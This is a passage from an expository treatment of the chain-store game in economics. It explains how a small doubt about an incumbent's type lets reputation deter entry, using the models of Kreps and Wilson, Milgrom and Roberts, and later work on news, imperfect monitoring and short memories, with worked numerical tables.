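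The last n challengers may enter, where n is the largest whole number for which bⁿ is at least μ. All earlier challengers stay out. The table gives n for several values of μ and b.

| Prior μ | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 10 | 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 20 | 43 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 30 | 65 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 61 | 131 |

When b is 1/2, making the doubt ten times smaller leaves only three or four more encounters open to entry. Rasmusen cites an unpublished example by Wilson in which the incumbent fights entry until seven periods from the end, although the chance that it is the unusual type is only 0.008. The example fits the same formula with b = 1/2, since (1/2)⁷ is just under 0.008.

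The columns for higher b show that the same doubt deters fewer challengers. In the earlier price-war example, where b was 0.8, a 10 percent doubt would keep out only the first 10 of 20 challengers. If b were 0.9, it wouldn't deter even the first, and a normal defender would expect to gain nothing from its reputation. When entry is tempting and a challenger loses little in a fight, the series may have to be very long before a small doubt deters anyone.

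Kreps and Wilson explain the intuition behind their result with a more general argument for why the number of exposed encounters doesn't grow with the length of the series. A challenger will enter only if the chance of a fight is no more than b. If a fight then happens, Bayes' rule divides the defender's reputation by that chance, so the reputation rises by a factor of at least 1/b. With b = 1/2, it at least doubles, so three such fights would raise it from 1/10 to at least 8/10. Nobody enters against a reputation above b, so at most three challengers can enter against a defender who always fights, however long the series is.

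A normal defender can exploit this by always fighting. If at most m challengers enter, it loses at most m in total from fighting and gains a from each of the other N − m challengers. Since a is greater than 1, its total payoff is positive whenever N is at least 2m. For every positive μ, the defender's average payoff per encounter approaches a as the series gets longer, but if μ is 0 the average is 0 at any length.

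Rosenthal had found it odd that a long series with an end should differ so much from an endless one. With a slight doubt about the defender, the two look much alike until near the end. But the theory still has a jump, now between no doubt at all and a slight doubt in a very long series. In a series of fixed length, the doubt must still reach a certain size. With 20 challengers and b = 1/2, μ must be greater than about one in a million to deter even the first.

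The thresholds depend on how many encounters remain, not on the stakes in each. Kreps and Wilson imagined splitting each encounter into K smaller ones, each with 1/K of the original stakes. In the example with a 10 percent doubt, only the last three small encounters would be exposed to challenge. If K were 10, these would amount to less than a third of one original encounter. As K grows, the challengers stay out until almost the last instant. A defender with many small opportunities to prove itself is therefore in a much stronger position than one with a few large ones.

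The model also gives the same result whether 20 challengers each have one chance to enter or a single rival has 20, as long as everyone knows the challengers' payoffs. A single rival whose toughness was in doubt would also have a reputation to protect.

### The value of a fragile reputation

Kreps and Wilson expected readers to complain that they had "loaded the deck" by making a reputation so easy to destroy. They admitted that they had, and remarked that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is.

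Suppose, in the example, that challenger 20 entered by mistake. A normal defender would lose 1 by fighting, but if it accommodated, it would lose a reputation worth 32 in the remaining encounters. Challengers know this, so they expect it to fight.

The defender's reputation would deter less entry if challengers were willing to overlook one accommodation, perhaps because they took it for an accident. A normal defender would then accommodate the first entry, since doing so wouldn't hurt its reputation. The first challenger could predict this and would enter, so the defender would use up the one overlooked accommodation without benefiting from it.

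Fighting can be worthwhile even if accommodating wouldn't destroy the reputation completely. In the example, an accommodation that reduced it from 1/10 to just below 1/16 would expose one more encounter. The defender would lose 2 to save 1, so fighting would be better. A smaller fall, to 1/15 for instance, would expose no further encounters, and a normal defender would prefer to accommodate.

Bayes' rule can't determine the size of this fall, because nobody expected an accommodation that early. Under a common assumption that Rasmusen calls passive conjectures, people keep their previous beliefs after a move they had thought impossible. That would ruin the equilibrium, because a normal defender would never fight challenger 20 if its reputation stayed at 1/10 after an accommodation. But passive conjectures are hard to justify here. A tough defender loses by accommodating and a normal one gains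 by it, so a challenger who sees an accommodation has good reason to think that the defender is normal.

Kreps and Wilson were less troubled by two other objections, that their defender has only two possible types and that it has only two possible replies. Milgrom and Roberts had obtained similar results with a continuous range of types. More replies might make it harder for a normal defender to pass as tough, because a tough defender could choose a fight so costly that no normal defender would copy it. Kreps and Wilson admitted that allowing only two replies made their task easier, but doubted that the restriction was crucial.

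### Plausible beliefs

The game has other sequential equilibria, and some of them are strange. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two challengers, b = 1/2 and μ = 2/3, so that the defender is probably tough. Challenger 2 enters anyway, and both types of defender accommodate, so the reputation stays at 2/3 and challenger 1 stays out. If the defender had fought, challenger 1 would have lowered the reputation to 1/4 and entered.

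Everyone in this equilibrium behaves rationally given their beliefs. Even a tough defender accepts the loss from accommodating challenger 2, because a fight would bring in challenger 1. Bayes' rule doesn't rule out the fall to 1/4, since nobody expected a fight. But the belief itself is wrong, because challenger 1 would take a fight as evidence that the defender was normal, although a tough defender has more reason to fight than a normal one.

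To exclude cases like this, Kreps and Wilson require the challengers' beliefs to be plausible, meaning that replacing accommodations with fights in a record must not lower the defender's reputation. In the example with two challengers, both would then stay out, since 2/3 is above both thresholds.

Plausible beliefs also make the prediction unique. Unless μ exactly equals a power of b, every sequential equilibrium with plausible beliefs leads to the play described above. This is because a higher reputation never hurts the defender. A tough defender can then fight without damaging its reputation, so it always does. Only a normal defender would ever accommodate, and working backwards from the last encounter determines the rest of equilibrium play. The beliefs that challengers would form after unexpected moves can still vary a little.

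This is a big improvement on the endless game, which has uncountably many equilibria. The requirement of plausible beliefs is also mild. Dilmé and Kolb don't need it, because their tough defender fights automatically instead of choosing to. Such a defender could never accommodate challenger 2, so the strange equilibrium can't arise.

### The choice of doubt

Kreps and Wilson raised a more serious objection themselves. If a tiny doubt can change the outcome so much, an analyst might be able to get any outcome by choosing the right doubt. They suspected this was true but had no proof. If it was, they wrote, the analysis would depend on how one chose the initial doubt, and "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this". Their approach required arbitrary assumptions about what challengers believed, whereas Rosenthal's had required them about how challengers would behave.

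Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the suspicion was largely correct. They considered two players who meet a large but finite number of times. Their result covers any pair of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player more than the other could hold it down to. For each such pair, they can design a "crazy" type whose presence makes those payoffs approximately an equilibrium outcome, however small the type's probability. In the simplest version, the crazy type follows the desired pattern of play until someone departs from it, then switches permanently to the equilibrium of the single encounter. Normal players follow the pattern too, to avoid triggering the switch.

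Suppose that b = 1/2, a = 2 and N = 20 as before, but the rare type fights only every second challenger and accommodates the others. The challengers still give this type a probability of 1/10 and are sure that the defender is otherwise normal. A normal defender will now imitate the alternating pattern, because fighting at the wrong time would reveal that it is normal. The ten challengers it is supposed to accommodate all enter. Of the other ten, the first seven stay out. The defender therefore expects 14, compared with 34 when the rare type always fights, although the challengers' doubt is no larger.

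The doubt can be improbable, but it has to concern a substantial difference in the defender's payoffs. *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2012) showed that if everyone knows the true payoffs are very close to the supposed ones, reputation has no effect, however long the series is. The result covers games in which players choose simultaneously and a single encounter can be solved by repeatedly eliminating inferior choices, but the chain-store game works in the same way. If challengers thought only that the defender might lose 0.9 instead of 1 by fighting, they would still be sure that it would accommodate the last of them and, by backward induction, all the others. For reputation to have an effect, they have to consider it possible that the defender would rather fight.

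Kreps and Wilson need only a simple doubt about the defender. The tough type differs from the ordinary defender only in its payoffs for each encounter, which make it fight every time. Other reputation models need a more elaborate doubt. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Weinstein and Yildiz point out, a doubt about whether the other player always cooperates or always defects changes nothing. The usual solution relies on a player who may be committed to tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. No fixed set of payoffs for the single encounter would directly produce that behaviour. Weinstein and Yildiz derive it from uncertainty about those payoffs, but only with players who don't know their own payoffs and have intricate beliefs about one another.

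A result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) makes the exact mixture of doubts less important. It concerns a long-lived player who faces a series of one-time opponents. This player has a fixed strategy to which it would most like to commit, which for a chain store is to fight every entry. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type who always plays that strategy, then in every Nash equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets at least nearly as much as it would from a real commitment. In the variation above, the alternating type limited the defender to 14 only because the challengers had ruled out a defender who always fights. If they had not, a patient defender could have done better in a long series by imitating that type.

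Levine and Fudenberg add that their result needs modifying when the players don't move simultaneously, because an observer may be unable to tell two strategies apart. This happens in the chain-store game whenever a challenger stays out, since nobody learns what the defender would have done. This does the defender little harm here, because it wants challengers to stay out anyway.

The result makes the choice of doubt less arbitrary, but someone still has to judge which types the challengers consider possible. Milgrom and Roberts accepted that this choice "may appear arbitrary" when no alternative to the standard model stands out as natural. They suggested looking for robust alternatives, meaning ones that aren't refuted by the behaviour they lead to. Fudenberg and Maskin thought an analyst could argue for or against an equilibrium based on the kind of irrationality it required. On that basis,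 a defender who fights everyone is a much better candidate than one who fights every second challenger, because a manager could easily hate losing customers to newcomers but would have no obvious reason to mind only half the time.

The best reply to the objection is that Selten's version also assumes a particular level of doubt, since it sets μ at exactly 0 and makes this common knowledge. Milgrom and Roberts list several reasons why real challengers would be less certain. The defender may have committed itself in a way they can't see. It may not have worked out the equilibrium and instead be acting on its own guesses about how they will respond. If it is a firm, it consists of many people with different aims and information, and there is no compelling reason for their joint decisions to maximize any single set of payoffs.

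Even challengers who all knew the defender's payoffs might stay out if those payoffs were not common knowledge, as in the earlier example with the open and hidden situations.

Selten's result holds only if every challenger is completely certain of the defender's payoffs and of every other challenger's certainty, and remains so whatever the defender does. In a real series of challengers, that is far less plausible than a few of them having some doubt, though an analyst who assumes a small chance of a tough defender may well have the details wrong.

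## The Milgrom and Roberts model: challengers who differ, and how many fights it takes

In the Kreps and Wilson model, nobody enters early in a long series, so no early price war breaks out. Milgrom and Roberts get fights by letting both challengers and defenders vary. Some challengers have so little to lose that they enter even if they expect a fight, and fighting costs some defenders less than others.

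They also changed what the challengers doubt. Many economists of the time thought predatory pricing was irrational because a price war loses money, the rival knows it can't last, and if the rival does leave, higher prices will attract another. Milgrom and Roberts built this argument into their model, so every defender who maximizes profit loses by fighting. But the challengers can't rule out that the defender follows a fixed rule instead of maximizing profit. With a small probability μ, the defender is tough and fights every entry. With another small probability, it shares every market. Otherwise the defender is normal, meaning that it chooses whether to fight or share based on profit.

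A fight only has to leave the challenger with less than it could have earned elsewhere, not drive it out of the market. Since challengers have different opportunities elsewhere, each has its own break-even chance b, which can be greater than 1. Normal defenders differ in x, their loss from one fight. Everyone knows how these numbers vary across the population, but each player knows only its own.

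### The cutoff rule

As in the Kreps and Wilson model, a defender who has accommodated anyone gets 0 from the rest of the series. After an entry, a normal defender with a clean record therefore compares the 0 it would get by accommodating with what it would earn later by keeping its record clean, minus the loss x from fighting now. Fighting is more attractive when x is smaller, so with n encounters left, a normal defender fights if its x is below a cutoff cₙ and accommodates if it is above.

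Kreps and Wilson's normal defender had to randomize when its reputation was low. Here it doesn't need to, because defenders with low fighting costs fight, those with high costs don't, and the challengers don't know which kind they face. If the defender fights with n encounters left, they learn that it is either tough or has a cost below cₙ.

A simple case shows how to find the cutoffs. Let v = 1 and μ = 0.1, with no discounting and, for now, no chance of the sharing rule. Suppose that x and each challenger's b are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that a challenger stays out then equals the probability of a fight.

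No normal defender fights the last challenger, so c₁ = 0. With two encounters left, the normal defenders who fight are those with costs below c₂, a fraction c₂ of them all. After a fight, the probability that the defender is tough is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9c₂). This is also the chance of a fight in the last encounter, and so the probability that the last challenger stays out. A defender exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent, so its loss from fighting equals its expected gain:

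c₂ = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9c₂).

The solution is c₂ = 0.28. Working backwards in the same way gives the other cutoffs. The table shows the chances of a fight for a defender nobody has tested yet.

| Encounters left | Cutoff cost, δ = 1 | Chance of a fight, δ = 1 | Cutoff cost, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
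| 5 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With five or more encounters left, even a defender that loses the most by fighting will fight. If the defender fights with three left, challengers learn that it is tough or that its x is below 0.62, and the next challenger's chance of meeting a fight rises from 35 to 54 percent.

Milgrom and Roberts proved that a defender who would fight with n encounters left would also fight with more left. They also proved that their game has only one sequential equilibrium. Because their tough defender fights automatically, they didn't need Kreps and Wilson's requirement of plausible beliefs.

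As μ shrinks towards zero, the defender's behaviour converges to Selten's prediction, but the challengers' behaviour doesn't. With two encounters left, the chance of a fight shrinks to zero. Let x₀ be the smallest loss from fighting among normal defenders, and suppose it is positive. If a fight does happen, the probability that it deters the last challenger then approaches x₀/(δv), or 1 if that is smaller. The probability can't settle below this limit, because then no normal defender would fight, and a fight would prove that the defender was tough.

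### Early tests and visible fights

So far the example has no early fights. With five or more encounters left, the defender is certain to fight any challenger who enters, and no challenger has b above 1, so none enters. Early fights can occur if the defender might follow the sharing rule. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it does, with the relative odds of the other types unchanged. An early challenger now faces a 90 percent chance of a fight, so the one challenger in ten with b above 0.9 enters.

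In a long series, the first test comes on average from the tenth challenger. If the defender fights, that one fight rules out the sharing rule. Later challengers then expect a fight for certain, so nobody else enters until four encounters remain. If the defender accommodates, everyone enters from then on.

Undeterrable challengers, whose b is above 1, are a second source of fights, and they keep arriving throughout the series. They may be firms that the defender can't harm much. A normal defender with low enough costs fights each of them anyway, since accommodating one would bring in all the other challengers. Rational firms can therefore end up in a real price war early in the series, even though both sides expected it.

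Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a firm with a strong reputation would rarely need to fight. In the middle of a long series, it fights only challengers whom no threat could have kept out, so each fight looks pointless when taken alone. The firm's record of fights can be misleading because it doesn't include the challengers who stayed away.

The result also doesn't depend on the challengers suspecting exactly these two rules. They could suspect that the defender will fight until some fixed number of markets remain and then stop forever. Milgrom and Roberts found that play would be much the same, as long as the probability that the defender's rule is to fight every entry doesn't shrink to zero.

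### What makes a reputation more valuable

In this model, a reputation is worth more to a defender who can use it more often, so the defender will bear a larger loss to get it. The cutoff rises with more encounters, as the table shows, and with shorter delays between them, which make δ larger. A defender who meets a challenger every month has more reason to fight than one who meets the same number of challengers a decade apart.

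The effect of δ grows with the number of encounters left. A higher δ makes later deterrence worth more today, so more normal defenders fight. Challengers expect this, so fewer enter, which makes a reputation even more valuable in the preceding encounter. Milgrom and Roberts call this a "snowballing effect". In the example, lowering δ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the cutoff by about 6 percent with two encounters left, 8 percent with three and 10 percent with four.

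Better outside options for the challengers have the same effect. A firm that could do nearly as well in another market has a low b, so a moderate chance of a fight keeps it away. Because deterrence then succeeds more often, fighting is also worthwhile for more defenders. Lower fighting costs and a larger μ have both effects too.

Milgrom and Roberts expected other kinds of reputation also to be worth more when they can be used more often. They suggested that social mobility might therefore have a drawback, because people who move around have fewer opportunities to reuse a reputation for honest dealing and so less reason to earn one. A defender's reputation is likewise worth less when there are long gaps between challengers. If several years pass between encounters, δ is small even for a defender who discounts each year only slightly.

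### How many challengers will test the defender

Kreps and Wilson's argument that only a few challengers can enter against a defender who always fights also works here, and it leads to a simple formula. Each fight raises the defender's reputation by a factor of at least 1/b. If b is the same for everyone, the reputation after k fights is therefore at least μ/bᵏ. No probability can exceed 1, so bᵏ must be at least μ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln b is negative, gives

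k ≤ ln μ / ln b.

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a general proof along the same lines.

If the challengers differ, b in the formula is the highest value among them. Milgrom and Roberts worked out the limit for a highest b of 0.25, at which even the keenest challenger could earn three quarters as much elsewhere as it would from a shared market. With a doubt of one in a thousand, at most 4 challengers enter. The limit rises only to 9 for a doubt of one in a million and 14 for one in a billion.

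These figures somewhat understate the number of tests, because 0.25 is a low value for b. With b = 0.9, a doubt of one in a thousand allows 65 tests instead of 4. If each fight is expensive, that difference may determine whether a reputation is worth having.

If some challengers have b above 1, they will keep entering, so the formula gives no overall limit. But it still applies to the rest. If the doubt starts at one in a thousand, at most 9 challengers with b of 0.5 or less will ever enter against a defender who always fights, however many undeterrable challengers turn up in between. This is because each entry by a challenger with b of 0.5 or less at least doubles the defender's reputation, and fighting an undeterrable challenger can't lower it.

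### The guarantee for a patient defender

Levine and Fudenberg used this kind of count to derive their payoff guarantee for a patient player. They calculated what a normal defender would get by fighting every entry. This let them avoid solving for the equilibrium, which would be hopeless if challengers could suspect the defender of following any of dozens of rules.

Suppose there is no end to the series and no challenger is undeterrable. If k is the limit on tests, the defender loses x at most k times and gains v in every other encounter. Early losses count most, so the worst case is that all k tests come first. The defender's average payoff per encounter, weighted by the discount factor, is then

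δᵏv − (1 − δᵏ)x.

In any Nash equilibrium, a normal defender must get at least this much, or it would switch to always fighting. As δ approaches 1, the expression approaches v, the defender's payoff from an unbreakable commitment to fight.

For example, let v = 2, x = 1, b = 0.5 and μ = 0.001, so that k is 9. The guarantee is 0.16 when δ is 0.9, 1.74 when δ is 0.99 and 1.97 when δ is 0.999. An impatient defender is guaranteed almost nothing, though it may still do well in practice. With δ at 0.99, reducing the doubt μ to one in a million lowers the guarantee only to 1.48. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 9* that the shortfall from v is roughly proportional to (1 − δ)|log μ|, so it can be small even when the doubt is far smaller than the defender's impatience, 1 − δ.

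The guarantee rules out many equilibria of the endless game, including the one in which every challenger enters and the store never fights. It also requires less agreement among the players than an equilibrium does. According to Wolitzky, it holds as long as the challengers respond sensibly to some expectation about the normal defender, even a wrong one, and the defender responds sensibly to them.

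This result concerns the defender's payoff and doesn't determine what the defender does. A normal defender can do at least as well as it would by always fighting, since it could choose to do that, but it may do better by accommodating at some point. The result also requires challengers to give some positive probability to a defender who always fights. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, makes the same point about a firm that wants customers to expect high effort. If the customers suspect only that the firm might be the kind that never makes an effort, their suspicion has no significant effect on the set of equilibria.

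Levine and Fudenberg's caveat about players who don't move simultaneously matters more in some other games than in the chain store's. In a restaurant, for example, customers first decide whether to come in, and the cook then decides whether to take trouble over the meal. If everyone believes the food is bad, nobody comes in, whatever the cook plans to do, so the cook can't prove them wrong. The cook can then guarantee no more than an empty restaurant earns.

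According to Wolitzky, later work handles this by calculating the guarantee as if opponents could hold any wrong belief about unreached choices, provided the record does not contradict it. This makes little difference for the chain store, because a challenger who wrongly expects the store to accommodate will enter, and the store can then correct the mistake by fighting.

### The highest cost worth bearing

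If a patient defender has to fight only a limited number of times, fighting is worthwhile however expensive each fight is, because the gains eventually outweigh any fixed loss. This no longer holds if a share q of challengers cannot be deterred, because the defender must then keep fighting for as long as it wants to keep its reputation.

Take the most favourable case, in which the series never ends and one fight convinces everyone that the defender will fight every entry from then on. Each later encounter then brings v with probability 1 − q and costs x with probability q. Fighting now is worthwhile if the loss is no greater than the discounted value of all those encounters:

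x ≤ (δ/(1 − δ)) × ((1 − q)v − qx).

The unknown x appears on both sides, because a defender who fights today is also taking on the later fights. Collecting the terms gives

x ≤ δ(1 − q)v / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

The product δ(1 − q) is the weight on the next encounter multiplied by the chance that its challenger can be deterred, and v is the gain if that challenger stays out. Dividing by 1 − δ(1 − q) adds up a whole run of such gains, since the right-hand side equals

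δ(1 − q)v + δ²(1 − q)²v + δ³(1 − q)³v + …

The second term, for example, is the gain from the second challenger after the fight, which the defender receives only if neither of the first two is undeterrable. One fight therefore deters challengers until the next undeterrable one arrives, when the defender has to decide again whether to fight. If q is 0, the deterrence is permanent, and the formula reduces to the earlier upper limit of δv/(1 − δ).

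The table gives the highest bearable cost of one fight as a multiple of v.

| Undeterrable share q | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 4.3 | 8.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

When every challenger is deterrable, a sufficiently patient defender can justify almost any loss from a fight. If even one challenger in ten is undeterrable, fighting is not worthwhile when a fight costs more than 9v, however patient the defender is. In general the limit is v(1 − q)/q, which is v times the average number of deterrable challengers between one undeterrable challenger and the next. Once half the challengers are undeterrable, no defender should fight if a fight costs more than v.

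The condition is equivalent to δ(1 − q) ≥ x/(x + v), so an undeterrable share of q is as bad for the defender as multiplying its discount factor by 1 − q. In Selten's game, where v is 3 and x is 2, fighting would be worthwhile in an endless series with δ = 0.9 as long as no more than about 55 percent of the challengers were undeterrable.

Milgrom and Roberts showed that the cutoff costs in their finite game approach this limit as the number of remaining encounters grows, provided some normal defenders have costs that high. If every normal defender's cost is above the limit, none ever builds a reputation. The size of μ affects how long the series must be before defenders with costs close to the limit will fight, but it does not change the limit or make fighting worthwhile for a defender whose cost is above it.

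A defender may have some control over q, since a harsher response can deter challengers that a mild one would not. The harsher response probably costs more, but it can still be the better choice. Suppose δ = 0.9 and a mild response costs 2v and leaves a quarter of challengers undeterrable. It is barely worth using, since the limit is 2.1v. A response that costs 3v but leaves only a tenth undeterrable is well below its limit of 4.3v.

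### Doubt about what others know

All of this assumes that every challenger has the same doubt about the defender. In Milgrom and Roberts's earlier example with two challengers, the early one stays out even when it knows that the store is ordinary, because the store can't tell whether the late challenger also knows this (the open situation) or doesn't (the hidden situation). Fighting lowers the store's payoff by 0.2 and brings a gain of 1 only in the hidden situation, so it is worthwhile if the store thinks the probability of that situation is above one fifth.

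The three situations were equally likely in the original example, but deterrence still works at much less favourable odds. Suppose the probability is 6 percent for a predator, 20 percent for the hidden situation and 74 percent for the open situation.

- An ordinary store gives the hidden situation a probability of 20/94, or 21 percent. This is just enough to make it fight.
- A late challenger who can't tell the hidden situation from a predator gives the predator a probability of 6/26, or 23 percent. Entry breaks even at 20 percent, so it stays out unless it has seen the store accommodate.
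- The early challenger can foresee both of these decisions and stays out in every situation.

So in 74 percent of cases all three players know that the store is ordinary, and the early challenger stays out all the same.

The early challenger may therefore stay out even when it knows the truth about the store. It would enter if the store learned that the late challenger knew too, because the store would then have nothing to gain from a fight. If each of a firm's rivals privately obtained its internal accounts and the firm never found out, its threat to fight could still deter them. Publishing the same accounts in a newspaper would make the threat useless, even if no rival learned anything new from them.

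## When a reputation for fighting cannot be built or kept

The models that restored deterrence assumed conditions that favoured the defender. The defender cared enough about the future, and challengers learned about it only from its own conduct. They saw every fight clearly, never forgot one, and had no reputations of their own to protect. Few real defenders face all of these conditions. The absence of some only weakens a reputation, but the absence of others makes it worthless.

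### Patience

Even a fight that deterred every later challenger in an endless series would repay a normal defender only under the patience condition given earlier:

δ > x/(x + v).

If the defender loses five times as much from a fight as it gains from deterring one challenger, δ must be above 5/6, or about 0.83. Suppose the defender gives each year 95 percent of the weight of the year before. Then δ is about 0.86 if a new challenger arrives every three years, which is high enough, but only about 0.81 if one arrives every four years.

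Fighting is harder to justify when the series has a known end. If x is 5v and δ is 0.9, a fight is worthwhile only if it deters at least eight later challengers. A normal defender therefore accommodates any of the last eight challengers in the series, however good its reputation.

Kreps and Wilson showed that when δ is too low, a normal defender accommodates the first challenger who enters, so only tough defenders ever fight. Challengers still stay out if the defender's reputation is already above b and enter if it is below, but a normal defender can't build on that reputation.

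In their model, a defender who meets the patience condition can deter early challengers if the series is long enough, however slight the challengers' doubt about the defender. This is no longer true if challengers can also learn about the defender from other sources.

### News about the defender

Dilmé and Kolb added public signals about the defender's type to the chain-store game with a tough type. After each encounter, whether or not anyone entered, everyone sees a signal such as a leaked memo or a set of accounts. The defender can't influence these signals. Any one of them may mislead, but on average they differ between tough and normal defenders.

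As in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, each encounter has two reputation cutoffs. A normal defender is certain to fight above the first, and the challenger stays out above the second, which is b times the first. Both cutoffs are lower in earlier encounters, because the defender then has longer to benefit from a reputation.

Without news, the early cutoffs shrink towards zero as the series gets longer, so any doubt about whether the defender is normal is enough to deter the first challengers if the series is long enough. News may keep these cutoffs above some positive level. If the defender's reputation starts below that level, the first challenger enters however many others follow. Over a very long series, nearly every challenger enters against a normal defender.

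Which of these happens depends on the cost of a fight. Suppose that b is 1/2 and a defender with a low reputation fights a challenger who was almost deterred. The fight doubles the defender's reputation, and the next challengers stay out. But the defender is in fact normal, so the signals tend to count against it. Eventually its reputation falls back to the challengers' cutoff, someone enters, and the defender has to decide again whether to fight. If this happens τ encounters after the fight, the fight has deterred τ − 1 challengers. For a very patient defender, the highest cost at which full deterrence is possible is therefore

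v(E[τ] − 1),

where E[τ] is the average value of τ. This limit is finite, because the signals expose a bluff in a finite time on average. Greater patience makes later gains more valuable, but the gains from this fight will have stopped by then.

To calculate E[τ], Dilmé and Kolb measured reputation by the logarithm of the odds that the defender is tough. At low reputations, a fight adds about ln(1/b) to this. When the defender is normal, each signal subtracts an average amount D, which measures how informative the signals are. This gives

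E[τ] = (ln(1/b) + m)/D,

where m is how far, on average, the reputation falls past the cutoff when it crosses it. There is no simple formula for m, but they found limits for it. The ranges below follow from those limits when b is 1/2 and the signals have a normal (bell-curve) distribution.

| Signals that point to the wrong type | Highest fighting cost for full deterrence, very patient defender |
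|---|---|
| 25% | Less than 1.4v |
| 37% | Between 2.1v and 4.9v |
| 43% | Between 11v and 17v |
| 47% | Between 48v and 59v |

The second row is their own worked example, in which a fight costs 5v. A fight deters fewer than five later challengers on average, so full deterrence fails at any δ. Without news, any δ above 5/6 would be enough. Even signals that are wrong more than a third of the time ruin the reputation of a defender whose fights are expensive.

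Challengers who can't be deterred force the defender to keep fighting, so they also put a finite limit on the cost worth bearing. News puts a finite limit on that cost too, even when every challenger can be deterred.

More informative signals can help an impatient defender. Such a defender cares mainly about the next encounter, and a more detailed signal can make the next report less likely to be bad enough to bring in a challenger. Very noisy signals can also help slightly, by giving a defender just below a cutoff some chance of rising above it.

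The result also depends on the series having an end. Dilmé and Kolb note that an endless series has an equilibrium with full deterrence whatever the signals, as long as the defender meets the patience condition. Challengers in that equilibrium expect even a normal defender to fight, because accommodating once would lead every later challenger to enter, so news about the defender's type makes no difference. But when fights cost too much for full deterrence in a long finite series, the endless series also has an equilibrium in which challengers enter whenever the defender's reputation is below a fixed cutoff.

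### Fights that challengers see imperfectly

In Kreps and Wilson's model, a defender that accommodates even once loses its reputation for fighting, which is why it is so unwilling to accommodate. If challengers can't be sure what the defender did, accommodating once harms it much less.

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) studied a long-lived player who meets a series of one-time opponents. Both sides move at the same time, and later opponents see only a noisy signal of what the long-lived player did. Any signal can follow any action, but its frequency depends on the action, so opponents could identify a fixed pattern of behaviour from a long record. The long-lived player may be normal, or may be a type who always takes an action that a normal player would avoid in a single encounter. In every Nash equilibrium, a normal player's reputation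 for being that type eventually falls to zero.

The proof assumes the opposite, that opponents remain unsure forever whether the player is tough or normal. They must then eventually stop learning, which can happen only if both types produce the same signals and so behave alike. But once opponents have nearly stopped learning, one more signal hardly changes their beliefs, so a normal player gains by no longer acting tough. After enough lapses, opponents can tell from the frequencies of the signals that the player is normal, which contradicts the assumption. Similarly, a store whose rivals could only estimate its prices might fight each price war a little less hard than a tough store would, until the difference became obvious.

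The reputation can still be valuable while it lasts. In an example from Cripps and colleagues, a player who could make an unbreakable commitment would earn 2 per period. If signals are right 90 percent of the time and nobody doubts that the player is normal, the player can earn at most 1.875. If there is a small doubt, a sufficiently patient player can expect at the start to average nearly 2, even though the doubt will eventually disappear. This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's guarantee, which applies only if the player is patient enough given their initial reputation. As the reputation falls, the required patience rises until the player no longer has enough.

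In the chain-store game, challengers see how the defender responds only when one of them enters, so a defender who deters them all avoids this kind of exposure. The risk is greater if challengers who cannot be deterred keep arriving, or if the defender must set its prices before it knows whether anyone will enter.

A reputation may not last even if challengers observe every action perfectly. If tough defenders also accommodate now and then, a single accommodation does not prove that a defender is normal, so a normal defender can sometimes accommodate without being exposed immediately. Cripps and colleagues concluded that a reputation lasts only if something keeps creating new doubt about the long-lived player's type. In some models, that type can change over time, as a firm's might when it replaces its managers.

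### Short records

Challengers may see only the defender's recent conduct. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) reports that Liu and Skrzypacz (2014) showed a patient player can still do as well as if it were really committed, provided its opponents see enough of its recent actions. How many they need to see depends on how likely they initially thought it was that the player was committed.

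Pei found a class of games in which even one period of memory is enough to sustain a reputation. In his main example, a seller chooses high or low effort and each buyer chooses whether to trust the seller. Buyers know only how many times the seller chose high effort in the last K periods. High effort costs the seller less when buyers trust the seller. A seller who would work to regain lost trust would therefore be more willing to work before losing it, so the seller never gains by using up a reputation and then rebuilding it. Buyers who see a perfect recent record can be confident of high effort, and a patient seller can secure their trust by always choosing high effort.

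The chain store's threat similarly costs it nothing when challengers stay out, but a town that nobody enters adds nothing to the store's record. If challengers could see only the last five towns, and the store had deterred entry in all five, they would see no fights. An accommodation would also drop out of view after five towns, so a normal store would lose less by accommodating and have less reason to fight.

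Longer memories have a drawback too. Suppose buyers expect a normal seller to make little effort once every K periods. A buyer who sees one lapse in the last K periods knows that the seller isn't the committed type, but puts the chance of another lapse today at only about 1/K. If K is large, the seller is still worth trusting, and so can keep lapsing at this rate without punishment. A defender with a long record of fights might similarly get away with an occasional accommodation, because challengers would know that the defender was the normal type but still expect it to fight nearly every time.

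The details of what opponents see also matter. In another of his models that Pei mentions, each opponent sees the last K actions in their exact order and what at least one earlier opponent chose. That model has an equilibrium in which the patient player gets no more than the payoff its opponents could hold it to.

### Publicity and imitation

Publishing an accurate record of a defender's past responses lets challengers see them more clearly, but it also gives normal defenders more reason to fight. Each fight is then weaker evidence that the defender is committed to fighting.

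*Reputation, Disclosure, and the Scope of Entry* analyzes this for the incumbent described earlier. If that incumbent is less capable, it responds to an early entry only for the sake of its reputation. When publication is unlikely, only capable incumbents respond, so a published response proves that the incumbent is capable. Above a certain chance of publication, less capable incumbents start responding too, and they do so more often as publication becomes more likely.

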